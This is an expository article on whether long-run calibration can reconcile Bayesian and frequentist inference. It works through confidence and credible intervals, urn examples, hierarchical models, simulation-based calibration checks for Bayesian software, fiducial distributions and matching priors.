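# Long-Run Calibration and Whether It Can Reconcile Bayesian and Frequentist Inference

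## What do the two schools mean by probability, and what is calibration?

Statistical inference means drawing conclusions about something unknown from limited data, such as estimating the average yield of a country's farms from a survey of a few hundred. These conclusions are uncertain, so statisticians attach probabilities to them, but for about a century two schools have disagreed about what those probabilities mean. Frequentists interpret a probability as a long-run frequency, the share of occasions on which something happens when similar conditions recur many times. Bayesians interpret it as a degree of belief, which a person can hold about anything, whether or not it recurs.

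Calibration is agreement between the probabilities assigned to claims and how often those claims turn out true. If someone makes many claims at 70% and about 70% of them are right, those claims are calibrated. Checking this requires only a record of what the person claimed and what happened. People can do it without first agreeing on what the 70% meant, so calibration looks like a test that both schools could use.

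### Frequency and degree of belief

In *Frequentist Probability and Frequentist Statistics*, Neyman (1977) joked that the first crook to load his dice discovered frequency probability. The crook must have noticed that a given die falls on each side with a persistent frequency, and that this frequency is a property of the die, as measurable as its weight. Insurance companies do something similar with mortality tables. Neyman, who created the theory of confidence intervals in the 1930s, wanted statistics to rest on such stable frequencies.

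The frequency view has trouble with single events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives the example of a coin tossed exactly once, whose actual frequency of heads is either 0 or 1 even if the coin is fair. Richard von Mises, who worked out a strict frequency theory, accepted that single events have no probability. He held that one particular person's "probability of death" has no meaning, however much a doctor knows about that person's health.

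Degrees of belief can apply to single events, but they need to be consistent with one another. Bruno de Finetti, one of the founders of modern Bayesianism, defined a person's probability for an event as the price at which that person would either buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Inconsistent prices can guarantee a loss. Suppose someone prices a bet on a home win at 0.3, a bet on an away win at 0.3, and a bet on either at 0.5. An opponent can sell this person the two separate bets for 0.6 in total and buy the combined bet for 0.5. The payouts cancel whatever the result, so the opponent keeps 0.1. Beliefs that obey the laws of probability are called coherent, and an opponent can't exploit them in this way.

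Coherence is a weak requirement, though, since a person can be coherent and still be 99.9% sure of something absurd. In 1926 Frank Ramsey proposed a further standard for beliefs, based on frequencies. If someone habitually judges yellow toadstools unwholesome, he said, the best degree of belief for them to have that a given yellow toadstool is unwholesome is in general the proportion of yellow toadstools that are. So the idea of judging beliefs against frequencies also has roots in the school that treats probability as degree of belief.

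The schools disagree about unknown quantities that don't vary. Neyman's example is a government that needs some average over all its farms on a given date. Chance decides which farms are in the sample, but the average itself is "just a fixed, but an unknown, number". Under the frequency interpretation there is nothing to count, so there is no probability that the average lies between, say, 40 and 50. A Bayesian can give the average a probability distribution because they are uncertain about it.

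A clinic that measures blood sugar is a different case. Patients' true levels vary, so they have a frequency distribution, and Neyman was happy to apply Bayes' theorem there. The difficulty was practical, because the clinic sees only error-prone measurements and has to estimate the distribution of true levels from them. Frequentists accept the theorem but object to using it when the unknown quantity has no frequency distribution.

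### One reading, two 95% statements

Suppose someone measures an unknown quantity θ once and gets the reading x = 3, using an instrument whose errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation 1. The model is the family of possible distributions for the data, here all the normal distributions with standard deviation 1. The parameter θ is the number that identifies one member of the family.

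A frequentist reasons about the error, x − θ. Whatever θ is, the error falls between −1.96 and 1.96 in 95% of measurements. In those measurements, θ is within 1.96 of x, so the rule "report x plus or minus 1.96" captures θ 95% of the time. The result is a 95% confidence interval, meaning an interval from a rule that captures the true parameter at least 95% of the time, whatever the parameter is. For the reading 3, the interval runs from 1.04 to 4.96.

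A Bayesian starts from a prior, a probability distribution over θ that leaves the reading out of account. The model supplies the likelihood, which is the probability (strictly, the probability density) of the actual reading under each possible value of θ. Bayes' theorem multiplies the two and rescales the product so that it adds up to 1:

$$p(\theta \mid x) = \frac{p(\theta)\,p(x \mid \theta)}{\int p(\theta')\,p(x \mid \theta')\,d\theta'}$$

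The result is the posterior, the distribution over θ given the reading. If the prior is flat, with the same weight on every value of θ, the posterior is proportional to the likelihood. For a reading of 3, the posterior is then proportional to exp(−(3 − θ)²/2), a bell curve in θ centred at 3 with standard deviation 1. Since 95% of the area under this curve lies between 1.04 and 4.96, that range is a 95% credible interval, meaning that it contains θ with 95% posterior probability.

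A flat prior over the whole number line has infinite total weight, so it is not a proper probability distribution and is best treated as an approximation. Stephens (2023), in *The Bayesian lens and Bayesian blinkers*, revisits an argument that the Bayesian Leonard Savage made about weighing a potato. If the prior varies by at most a few per cent within five standard deviations of the reading (between −2 and 8 here) and is never enormously larger further out, the posterior is very nearly the one above.

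The posterior also yields a predictive distribution, which is a distribution for data not yet seen, found by averaging the model over the current beliefs about θ. A second reading from the same instrument is uncertain because of its new error and the remaining doubt about θ. Each has variance 1, so the predictive distribution is normal with mean 3 and standard deviation √2, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.23 to 5.77. Predictions matter for calibration because someone can check them against the second reading when it arrives, even though the true θ may never be known.

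Both schools report the interval 1.04 to 4.96 and label it "95%". The Bayesian means that, given this reading and this prior, the probability that θ lies in the interval is 95%. The frequentist means that the rule used to compute the interval gives intervals that contain θ 95% of the time. Neyman objected to applying the 95% to the particular numbers instead of the rule. If θ is 5, the claim becomes "5 lies between 1.04 and 4.96 with probability 95%", which is absurd because 5 lies outside the interval and the probability is zero. If θ is 2, the probability is one, and neither value is of any interest.

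Most people nevertheless read the confidence level as the probability that the particular interval they computed contains the parameter. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, call this the Fundamental Confidence Fallacy and find it in textbooks and in the writings of prominent advocates of confidence intervals. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of empirical studies, found the misreading in every population studied, including people with long experience. Stephens, however, argues that for the normal mean, reading a confidence interval as a credible interval amounts to assuming a diffuse prior, and does harm only where that assumption is doubtful, for instance where there is good reason to expect θ to be very close to zero.

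### Three long runs

People use "the time" in "right 95% of the time" to mean three different sequences, and much confusion comes from switching between them.

Coverage is the proportion of intervals that contain the parameter when the data are repeated and the parameter stays fixed. If θ is 5 and we take many new readings, forming the interval x ± 1.96 each time, about 95% of the intervals will contain 5. The reading of 3 gives one of the 5% that miss. Nobody does this in practice, as Bayarri and Berger (2004) stress in *The Interplay of Bayesian and Frequentist Analysis*. Instead, a statistician calculates the coverage from the model.

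In practice, people use the same rule on many problems, each with its own θ. Average coverage is coverage averaged over a stated distribution of θ, such as a prior. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) describes the contrast between averaging over θ and fixing it in terms of the data. To assess a method over repeated data sets, a Bayesian averages over the predictive distribution that the prior implies, while a frequentist averages over the distribution of the data at one fixed θ.

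If a rule has 95% coverage at every parameter value, about 95% of its intervals will contain the true value over a long run of problems, however much the problems differ and wherever their parameter values come from. Berger (2023) gives a short proof in *Four Types of Frequentism and Their Interplay with Bayesianism*. Each interval scores 1 if it contains its own θ and 0 if it misses. The expected score is 0.95 whatever θ is, so by the law of large numbers the average score converges to 0.95. Neyman complained that colleagues kept missing this, and illustrated it by simulating 100 experiments with several different true values. Two 90% rules each captured the truth about 90% of the time, but one gave much more precise estimates, so a correct rate alone doesn't make a rule good.

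The guarantee does not hold in reverse, because a procedure can have 95% coverage on average without having 95% coverage at each value of θ. Suppose a statistician ignores the reading and always reports the interval from −1.96 to 1.96. If the θs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the interval contains θ 95% of the time, so the average coverage is 95%. But coverage is 100% when θ is 1 and zero when θ is 3. The average also depends on the distribution of θ. If the θs cluster around 3 instead, with the same spread, it drops to about 15%.

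The remaining long run is one forecaster's record over a sequence of different events, such as rain on Tuesday, an election result, or a patient's recovery. It doesn't require a parameter or a model. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, calls a forecaster well calibrated if, for example, 30% of the events given a probability of 30% occur in the long run. Because the forecasts are made in sequence, it also matters whether the forecaster gets feedback, meaning they learn how each event turned out before making the next forecast.

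Interval statements can go into such a record too, because "θ lies between 1.04 and 4.96" is either true or false. Podobnik and Živko, in *Towards Reconciliation between Bayesian and Frequentist Reasoning*, define calibration for intervals as a match between the stated probability and the fraction of intervals that contain the actual value. Checking this match requires someone to find out the actual value, and the record can then contradict the calculation. If the instrument's errors really had a standard deviation of 2, the coverage calculated from the model would still be 95%, but the intervals would capture θ only about 67% of the time.

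### Drawing a calibration curve

To draw a calibration curve, group the forecasts by their stated probability, count how often the event happened in each group, and plot the observed share against the stated one. Suppose a weather forecaster leaves this (invented) record:

| Stated chance of rain | Days | Days with rain | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| 30% | 150 | 51 | 34% |
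| 50% | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 70% | 120 | 78 | 65% |
| 90% | 80 | 60 | 75% |

If the first column is plotted on the horizontal axis and the last on the vertical, perfect calibration is the diagonal line where the two are equal. These points form a flatter line, above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right. This is the usual pattern of overconfidence, where forecasts of 10% and 90% should have been nearer the middle.

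Some of the scatter is due to chance. If the days are independent, a perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 30% on 150 days will typically see the event on a share of those days within about 4 percentage points of 30%, so 34% is consistent with good calibration. On 200 days at 10%, the typical error is about 2 points, so 20% is far outside the expected range. If the forecasts take many values (31%, 32%, 33%), the analyst has to pool neighbouring ones and judge how wide to make the pools. Narrow pools are noisy, and wide ones can hide errors that cancel.

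A calibration curve can lie on the diagonal even when the forecasts are useless. It rained on 279 of the 650 days, or 43%, so someone who forecast 43% every day would have been perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts would not have helped anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Such forecasts lack sharpness, which is how close forecasts come to 0% and 100% rather than staying near the average rate.

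Both schools have reasons to care about records like this. Bayarri and Berger argue that a Bayesian whose 90% credible intervals held the unknown value only 70% of the time would have to admit that something was badly wrong. *Calibrating Bayesian Inference* (2025) describes a growing number of statisticians on both sides who want to judge methods by their performance over repeated samples. The British statistician Maurice Kendall made a stronger claim in 1949, that neither school can build a complete theory without the other's ideas.

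However, the normal mean is an easy case. Berger (2003) notes in *Could Fisher, Jeffreys and Neyman Have Agreed on Testing?* that all three endorsed the plus-or-minus-1.96 interval and disagreed only about its meaning, which did little harm in practice. On other questions, the numbers differ too. Suppose ten readings have an average 2.3 standard errors from zero, and we ask whether the true mean is exactly zero. Neyman, having fixed an error rate of 5% in advance, would reject zero and report the 5%. Harold Jeffreys, a Bayesian, would start from even odds and a conventional prior and report a 28% probability that the mean is zero. The next question is whether the dispute is settled if both schools accept a frequency test.

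## Are Bayesian probabilities right as often as they say if the prior is right?

A Bayesian can pass a frequency test by mathematics alone, as long as the prior and the model are right. Suppose a computer picks a value of θ from a distribution p(θ) and then generates data x from the model p(x | θ). A statistician who knows both distributions, but not the value of θ, works out the posterior and reports an interval C(x) with posterior probability d. The joint probability of θ and x factors in two ways:

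$$p(\theta)\,p(x \mid \theta) = p(x)\,p(\theta \mid x)$$

The left side follows the order in which the computer worked. The right side describes another procedure, which draws the data from their overall distribution p(x) and then draws θ from the posterior. Since the two sides are equal, both procedures produce the same pairs equally often. In the procedure on the right, θ lands in C(x) with probability d whatever x is, because the statistician chose C(x) to have that posterior probability. Averaging over x therefore gives d again:

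$$P(\theta \in C(x)) = \int p(x)\,P(\theta \in C(x) \mid x)\,dx = \int p(x)\,d\;dx = d$$

So the interval's coverage, averaged over parameters drawn from the prior, is exactly d. The proof works for any way of choosing the interval (the shortest, the central one, or one that starts at the lowest possible value), provided the choice depends only on the data. The result also holds for each possible data set separately. For example, a 95% credible interval contains θ in 95% of the cases in which the reading was 3.

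Neyman accepted this in his 1937 paper on confidence intervals. He called the Bayesian answer "theoretically perfect" where statisticians know the prior, but thought such cases exceptional, for reasons that his later examples of the farms and the clinic illustrate. When the prior was unknown, Harold Jeffreys and others used a flat one. Neyman objected that the resulting probabilities need not match frequencies. Among many experiments that gave identical data, the share with θ in the stated range could be far from the calculated posterior probability.

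### Urns with an unknown mix of balls

A small example shows how far off the share can be. In *On Consistent and Calibrated Inference about the Parameters of Sampling Distributions*, Podobnik and Živko (2005) imagine many urns of red and white balls, each with its own unknown fraction θ of white balls. Someone draws one ball from each urn and wants an interval for that urn's θ.

A uniform prior spreads probability evenly over values of θ, the fraction of white balls, from 0 to 1. The posterior density is then 2θ after a white ball and 2(1 − θ) after a red one. After a white ball, the probability that θ exceeds c is 1 − c², which equals one half at c = 0.707. The density increases with θ, so the shortest 50% interval runs from 0.707 to 1. After a red ball, by symmetry, it runs from 0 to 0.293.

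Now take an urn that is 80% white. It lies in the upper interval, so the statistician is right about it whenever the ball is white, which is 80% of the time. An urn that is 60% white lies in neither interval, and the statistician is wrong about it whichever ball comes out. If the urns really are spread evenly from 0 to 1, these successes and failures average out as the theorem requires:

$$\int_{0.707}^{1}\theta\,d\theta + \int_{0}^{0.293}(1-\theta)\,d\theta = 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5$$

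But if every urn is exactly half white, the 50% intervals are never right. If the proportions of white balls instead cluster around one half, following a Beta(2,2) distribution with density 6θ(1 − θ), the intervals are right 34% of the time on average.

The direction of the error depends on the choice of interval as well as on the prior. A Bayesian with the same uniform prior might prefer the central 50% interval, which leaves 25% of the posterior on each side. It runs from 0.5 to 0.866 after white and from 0.134 to 0.5 after red. This interval always misses the true fraction when the urn is nearly pure, rather than when it is evenly mixed. The table gives the percentage of intervals that contain the true fraction, counting the endpoints as inside, for both intervals and for a cruder rule that reports 0.5 to 1 after white and 0 to 0.5 after red.

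| How white the urns are | Shortest 50% interval | Central 50% interval | Crude rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Beta(2,2), bunched around one half | 34% | 60% | 69% |
| All exactly half white | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| All 90% white | 90% | 0% | 90% |

With the correct prior, the stated probability again matches how often the intervals are right on average. A statistician who knows that the urns follow Beta(2,2) could report 0.614 to 1 after white and 0 to 0.386 after red, and would be right for half of the urns but wrong for every half-white one. The theorem guarantees only the average rate, not the rate for any particular kind of urn. Some special priors do better, at least approximately, and need a separate section.

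Podobnik and Živko add that other popular "non-informative" priors have similar problems. With the prior proportional to 1/(θ(1 − θ)), for example, the posterior after a single white ball has infinite total weight, so it has no 50% interval. They advise assigning no prior probabilities when there is no prior information, and drawing more balls.

### A rate that holds for any mixture of problems

The crude rule gives a 50% confidence interval. If an urn is mostly white, the rule is right whenever a white ball comes out, which happens more than half the time, and the same goes for red. If exactly half the balls are white, the rule is always right, because that proportion lies in both intervals. So the rule is right at least half the time whatever the urns contain, even if we know nothing about where they came from.

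It achieves this with intervals 0.5 wide, while the shortest credible interval is 0.293 wide. It is also often right more than 50% of the time, so the stated rate is too low. Neyman acknowledged that when the data can take only separate values, like white and red, there may be no rule with exactly the stated rate unless statisticians use some artificial device. Otherwise they have to settle for a rule that is right at least that often. The Bayesian with the uniform prior gets a narrower interval and a rate of exactly 50%, but both rely on an assumption about the urns that a single draw from each cannot check.

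If a rule keeps its stated rate at every parameter value, it also keeps that rate over a run of unrelated problems, as Berger's proof shows. Neyman based his 1937 case for confidence intervals on this property. He compared the statistician to the designer of a game of chance who cannot control the gamblers' bets but gives the bank the same chance of winning on every bet. The gamblers' choices stand for the unknown parameter values. To extend the comparison, a Bayesian interval is like a game in which the bank's chance of winning depends on the bet, but averages out to the intended rate if the gamblers choose in the proportions the designer expected. Both guarantees depend on the model being correct.

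Bayarri and Berger think that frequentists ask for too much when they insist that a procedure achieve its stated rate at every parameter value. They consider 50 draws instead of one, and a slightly modified Bayesian 95% interval. Its coverage varies with the true fraction and falls to 88.4% at fractions of 0.049 and 0.951, so a textbook frequentist would have to call it an 88.4% procedure. But in practice the true fraction differs from problem to problem. When Bayarri and Berger averaged the coverage over nearby values, roughly as if the fractions in practice varied by 0.05 or more, the result was close to 95% everywhere.

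This is a sensible compromise for the 50-draw interval, because that interval's coverage is poor only over narrow ranges. It wouldn't fix the shortest interval in the one-ball example, which always misses the true proportion when the urn is between 29.3% and 70.7% white. Averaging over a neighbourhood of 0.05 around one half still gives coverage of zero or nearly zero.

### Putting a prior on the prior

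A statistician who doesn't know the distribution of the parameters can treat it as another unknown and estimate it with a hierarchical model. The model has one level for the data given each θ, another for how the θs vary across the population, and a prior at the top for features of that population, such as its average and spread.

This works well for Neyman's blood-sugar clinic. Suppose the errors in the readings have variance 1 and are independent of the true levels. The variance of the readings is then 1 plus the variance of the true levels, so if thousands of readings have a variance of about 2, the true levels have a variance of about 1. If the true levels also follow a normal distribution, the posterior for each patient is centred halfway between that patient's reading and the clinic's average, and the 95% interval extends 1.39 to either side instead of 1.96. Neyman credited Herbert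 Robbins with the "brilliant idea" of using the accumulated data to make up for an unknown prior, which Robbins called empirical Bayes.

The shorter interval is right at the stated rate on average over patients, but the rate varies from patient to patient. For a patient whose true level is at the clinic's average, it is right 99% of the time. For a patient three standard deviations from that average, it is right only 41% of the time, while the ordinary confidence interval would still be right 95% of the time. The clinic may be happy with this, though mistakes could matter most for the unusual patients.

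A hierarchical model also deals with a paradox that Podobnik and Živko describe using urns. Suppose white balls are rare, and let μ be the expected number of white balls in a long series of draws from an urn. If every ball drawn is red, a flat prior on μ gives a 5% posterior probability that μ is above 3. If the same happens with 100 urns and the analyst treats them as independent, the probability that at least one has μ above 3 is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99%. Podobnik and Živko point out that the analyst has become nearly certain that there are white balls by drawing only red ones.

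They blame the use of priors in such cases altogether, but much of the problem comes from assuming independence, which prevents the analyst from learning anything about one urn from the other 99. Suppose instead that the values of μ follow an exponential distribution with an unknown mean, and the analyst puts a flat prior on that mean. After a hundred all-red results, the mean is very likely close to zero, and the probability that any of the urns has μ above 3 is negligible.

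Formally, the difficulty only moves up a level. The theorem now applies to the whole hierarchy, and it guarantees calibration only on average over many populations drawn from the top-level prior, whereas the statistician has one population. In practice the top-level prior matters less as the number of patients or urns grows, but only if the data carry information about the population, and sometimes they don't.

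The one-ball urns are such a case. The chance of drawing a white ball from a randomly chosen urn is the average white fraction, which is one half whether the urns are spread evenly from 0 to 1 or are all exactly half white. Both populations yield about 50% white balls, so even a million urns would not help to tell them apart. Yet the shortest interval contains the urn's white fraction 50% of the time in the first population and never in the second. Given an average of one half, the draws will not change the analyst's beliefs about how the urns are spread.

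Drawing two balls from each urn (and replacing the first) changes this. The two balls match in 67% of urns if the white fractions are evenly spread, 60% if they follow a Beta(2,2) distribution, and 50% if every urn is half white. With a thousand urns, the typical chance error is about 1.5 percentage points, small enough to tell these percentages apart. But pairs only let us estimate the average and variance of the white fractions. Distinguishing populations that share both but differ in shape requires more draws per urn.

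### Using the theorem to check software

In a simulation, the parameters are certain to come from the prior, because the programmer draws them from it. Most posteriors have no simple formula like 2θ, so a program has to approximate them, typically with a large set of random draws. Both the code and the approximation can be wrong. A correct posterior has exactly the right average coverage when the parameters come from the prior, so a program whose intervals have the wrong average coverage in a simulation must contain an error. *Simulation-Based Calibration*, a chapter of the user's guide to the widely used Bayesian program Stan, states the underlying idea in a heading, "Bayes is calibrated by construction."

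Cook, Gelman and Rubin (2006), in *Validation of Software for Bayesian Models Using Posterior Quantiles*, turned this into a systematic test. They drew parameters from the prior, simulated data, ran the program, and recorded the share of the program's draws that lay below the true value. Over many repetitions this share should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, which amounts to checking intervals of every size at once. They tried the test on a program for a model with six groups of observations, in which they had planted mistakes. One version used the total number of observations instead of the number in each group, and after only 20 simulated data sets the test statistics for all the parameters were extreme. Another used a prior variance of 5 instead of 25. The statistics were most extreme for the parameter with the wrong prior and for a ratio that involved it, which helped locate the mistake.

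The test could raise false alarms, though. With a finite number of draws the share can be exactly 0 or exactly 1, and the formula that Cook and colleagues used for their summary turns those values into infinities. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, showed the test flagging serious problems in a simple regression that the software was in fact fitting correctly. They replaced the share with a count, and their version, simulation-based calibration, goes like this:

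1. Draw a "true" parameter value from the prior.
2. Simulate a data set from the model with that value.
3. Run the program on the simulated data and take L independent draws from its posterior.
4. Count how many of these draws are smaller than the true value. The count is the rank statistic, a whole number from 0 to L.
5. Repeat many times and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the program is correct, the true value and the program's L draws all come from the same distribution, the posterior given the simulated data, so all L + 1 possible ranks of the true value are equally likely. With nine draws, each rank from 0 to 9 should turn up 10% of the time. The true value should therefore lie between the smallest and largest draws 80% of the time, so the range of the draws is an 80% interval.

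The shape of the histogram helps show what is wrong with the program's posteriors. If they are too narrow, the true value falls outside all the draws too often, and the histogram is high at both ends. If they are too wide, the histogram has a hump in the middle. If the draws tend to be too low, the true value exceeds most of them and the high ranks fill up. Many programs produce each draw by a small step from the previous one, so neighbouring draws resemble each other. This clumping also raises the ends of the histogram, and it can be remedied by keeping only draws that are far enough apart in the sequence.

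Talts and colleagues tried this on several models, mostly with 10,000 simulated data sets and 100 draws from each posterior. When they simulated the parameters from a prior ten times as wide as the one in the fitted model, the histogram was high at both ends, as expected. A fast approximate method got the slope in a simple linear regression badly wrong. Another approximation, for a map of HIV prevalence in Kenya, showed only a slight bias, and they judged it good enough for a country where prevalence is around 5%, but not for one where it is 0.1%. The main drawback is the computing time, because the analyst has to fit hundreds or thousands of simulated data sets before looking at the real one.

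Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. Talts and colleagues say that it checks only the computation, not whether the model is rich enough to contain the truth. It can also miss bad computation. A program that ignores the data and returns draws from the prior would pass, because the true value also came from the prior and so the ranks are even. The interval from −1.96 to 1.96 had the same weakness, since it ignored the reading and still had 95% average coverage.

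One way around this is to rank a quantity that depends on the data as well as the parameter, such as the likelihood. The true value generated the data, so it usually fits them better than random draws from the prior do. It therefore ranks high too often, which exposes the useless program. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation: The Choice of Test Quantities Shapes Sensitivity* (2022) works out, for some simple models, which wrong posteriors would still pass the check.

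Others have changed the test. Yao and Domke (2023), in *Discriminative Calibration*, object that ranks treat one quantity at a time, which makes errors in how parameters vary together hard to see, and that running many such tests creates further problems. They instead train a classifier on the simulations to tell true values from the program's draws, and use its accuracy to measure how far the program's posterior is from the correct one. If the program is correct, the classifier can do no better than guess. *Prior-Posterior Derived-Predictive Consistency Checks for Post-Estimation Calculated Quantities of Interest (QOI-Check)* (2024) extends such checks to the quantities that researchers calculate from a fitted model, which are often the ones they report.

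The rank test is also now a standard way to test neural networks that learn to produce posteriors directly from simulated examples. *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2025) used 1,000 pairs of known parameters and data, with 500 posterior draws for each. On an artificial problem with normal distributions, most of the methods came close to even ranks, but networks trained only on simulations did not. On data from a wind tunnel, no method produced even ranks.

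## When does a Bayesian interval have its stated coverage at every parameter value?

Outside a simulation, nobody draws the parameters from the prior, so a Bayesian may want intervals that contain the true value at the stated rate whatever that value is. A prior that produces such intervals is called a matching prior. The flat prior for a normal mean is one, because it reproduces the plus-or-minus-1.96 rule exactly. For models with one continuous parameter, there is a precise condition for an exact matching prior to exist, and few models satisfy it.

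### The condition for one parameter

The model's cumulative distribution function, F(x; θ), is the probability that a reading is at most x when the parameter is θ, so it gives the percentile at which x would fall. A reading of 3 from the instrument in the first example would be at the 98th percentile if θ were 1, at the 50th if θ were 3, and at the 2nd if θ were 5. Suppose, as here, that readings vary continuously and that F falls from 1 to 0 as θ increases.

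Whatever the true θ is, the percentile F(x; θ) of a random reading x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so it is below 0.95 for 95% of readings. Because F decreases with θ, it is below 0.95 exactly when θ is above L(x), the parameter value that would put x at the 95th percentile. For a reading of 3, L(x) is 1.36. At every θ, the claim "θ is above L(x)" is therefore right for 95% of readings, and the same method works for any other percentage.

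A posterior has bounds of its own. Its 95% lower bound is the value that the parameter exceeds with 95% posterior probability. Suppose these bounds are right at their stated rates for every percentage and at every θ. Then the posterior probability that the parameter exceeds the true θ must be spread evenly between 0 and 1 over repeated readings, just as the percentile is. If larger readings always raise this posterior probability, it can only be spread that way by being equal to the percentile:

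$$P(\text{parameter} > \theta \mid x) = F(x;\theta)$$

Taking the derivative of both sides with respect to θ gives the condition on the posterior density:

$$p(\theta \mid x) = \left|\frac{\partial F(x;\theta)}{\partial \theta}\right|$$

Podobnik and Živko state it in this form, with the absolute value to allow for models in which F increases with θ. For the normal mean, F is Φ(x − θ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The absolute value of its derivative in θ is a normal density centred at x, which is the posterior from a flat prior. Two-sided intervals also have their stated coverage. The central 95% interval runs from the 97.5% bound to the 2.5% bound, so it captures θ in 97.5% − 2.5% = 95% of cases.

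### Fisher's fiducial distribution and the confidence distribution

The right-hand side of the condition contains no prior. In 1930 the British statistician R. A. Fisher proposed using it as a probability distribution for the parameter, which he called the fiducial distribution. *Fiducial inference then and now* (Dawid, 2020) explains the argument using Fisher's original example, the correlation between two quantities. Before the data arrive, the percentile F(x; θ) is evenly spread between 0 and 1 whatever θ is. Fisher assumed that it is still evenly spread once x is known. Since x is now fixed, this assumption gives θ a distribution. Savage described the argument as a bold attempt to get a Bayesian posterior without a prior.

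The doubtful step is applying the even spread to one particular reading. Buehler (1979), in *Fiducial Inference*, supports this step with an example. Suppose someone measures many quantities, later learns their true values, and shifts each reading and its true value by the same amount so that the reading becomes 3. The shifted true values then form a bell curve around 3 with standard deviation 1, which is the fiducial distribution for a reading of 3.

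This is correct, but the sliding mixes the readings of 3 with all the others. If every true value were either 0 or 10, almost every quantity that really gave a reading of 3 would have a true value of 0, and the fiducial distribution would be badly wrong about those quantities. Fisher tried to exclude such cases by requiring that there be no prior information about the parameter, a condition Dawid calls vaguely stated.

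Most statisticians gave up on Fisher's fiducial inference, and some called it his "biggest blunder". But the distribution function it produces is useful, and frequentists have revived it as the confidence distribution. Singh and Xie (2011), in *Discussion of "Is Bayes Posterior just Quick and Dirty Confidence?"*, define a confidence distribution as any distribution function over the parameter, calculated from the data, whose value at the true parameter is evenly spread between 0 and 1 over repeated data sets. It gives confidence bounds at every level.

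Singh and Xie treat the confidence distribution as an estimate of θ, like a single best guess or an interval, but one that uses a whole curve instead of one or two numbers. It doesn't require believing that θ is random. Fisher's recipe often yields a confidence distribution, but other methods can too. They mention applications such as combining independent studies and bringing expert opinion into a frequentist analysis.

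### Lindley's theorem

In 1958 the Bayesian Dennis Lindley asked when a fiducial distribution is also a posterior for some prior. The answer takes only a few lines. With a prior π(θ), the posterior is π(θ)f(x; θ)/m(x), where f is the density of the data (the derivative of F with respect to x) and m(x) is the integral that makes the posterior add up to 1. Putting this into the condition gives

$$\pi(\theta)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x} = -\,m(x)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta}$$

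Now measure the data and the parameter on new scales, u = ∫m(x)dx and v = ∫π(θ)dθ. By the chain rule, ∂F/∂x is m(x) times ∂F/∂u, and ∂F/∂θ is π(θ) times ∂F/∂v. The factors π and m cancel, leaving

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial u} = -\frac{\partial F}{\partial v}$$

So F does not change when u and v increase by the same amount, and therefore depends only on u − v. This makes v a location parameter for u, meaning that it shifts u's distribution without changing its shape, and the prior is flat on the scale of v. A match is possible only if some change of scales turns the problem into one about a location parameter with a uniform prior. Buehler adds that the prior must be improper (have infinite total weight) if the location parameter has to range over the whole number line. In that case, no proper prior, even one that records real knowledge, gives exact coverage at every parameter value.

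Fraser (2011), in *Is Bayes Posterior just Quick and Dirty Confidence?*, gives another explanation of the restriction, based on how fast a reading moves as θ changes while its percentile stays fixed. The prior that turns the likelihood into confidence is this speed, |dx/dθ|, at the observed reading. In a location model the speed is always 1, so the prior is flat. But if the standard deviation of the readings grows with the mean, the speed depends on how far the observed x lies from θ. The "prior" then depends on the data, which a real prior cannot do.

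The average lifetime τ of an unstable particle does satisfy the condition. The particle has decayed by time t with probability F(t; τ) = 1 − exp(−t/τ), so

$$\left|\frac{\partial F}{\partial \tau}\right| = \frac{t}{\tau^2}\,e^{-t/\tau}$$

The likelihood is (1/τ)exp(−t/τ), and multiplying it by the prior 1/τ gives exactly this posterior. The location parameter is log τ, because log t equals log τ plus an error whose distribution is the same for every τ. The prior 1/τ is flat in log τ. If a particle decays after 5 picoseconds, the central 90% credible interval for τ runs from 1.7 to 97 picoseconds, which is very wide because it is based on a single particle. An interval computed this way contains τ whenever t/τ is between 0.051 and 3.00, which happens 90% of the time whatever τ is.

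Someone else might express ignorance with a flat prior on the decay rate, 1/τ. The 90% interval then runs from 1.1 to 14 picoseconds. Intervals made this way contain the true lifetime only 69% of the time at every value of τ, so their average coverage is also 69% over any population of particles. The theorem on average coverage does not apply because the prior has infinite total weight, which leaves no average to take. If the analyst cuts the prior off at some maximum rate, average coverage over the prior is 90% again, but coverage stays close to 69% for particles that decay at rates far below the cutoff.

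Lindley also found that fiducial distributions can be inconsistent. For one model, he used the fiducial distribution from a first observation as the prior for a second, and the result differed from the fiducial distribution based on both observations together. Such a distribution can't be updated like an ordinary probability distribution, and Lindley took this as a reason to reject Fisher's method.

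### Several parameters

*Fiducial and Posterior Sampling* (2020) calls a theorem that Fraser published in 1961 the best result so far for models with several parameters. The theorem covers models with a symmetry like the one between units of measurement. Suppose temperature readings are normal with unknown mean μ and standard deviation σ. Converting from Celsius to Fahrenheit stretches and shifts the readings, which changes μ and σ, but the readings are still normal. For each pair (μ, σ), exactly one combination of stretch and shift turns readings with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 into readings with mean μ and standard deviation σ.

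For models like this, the fiducial distribution equals the posterior from the right Haar prior, the prior whose weight on any set of conversions doesn't change when the same extra conversion is made before each of them. For the mean μ and standard deviation σ, this prior is 1/σ, and it produces the usual confidence interval based on Student's t distribution. If five readings have an average of 3 and a sample standard deviation of 1, the 95% interval for μ runs from 1.76 to 4.24, and intervals made this way contain μ 95% of the time whatever μ and σ are. If the extra conversion is made after each one instead, the invariant prior is 1/σ², the interval narrows to between 1.97 and 4.03, and the coverage is 92%.

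Dawid describes a difficulty with this, which J. G. Mauldon discovered in 1955. Some models have more than one suitable symmetry. For two correlated normal quantities, such as height and weight, one symmetry takes height first and another takes weight first, and they lead to different priors and posteriors. Fraser's answer was to make the choice of symmetry part of the model, which requires the statistician to supply information that the distribution of the data does not provide.

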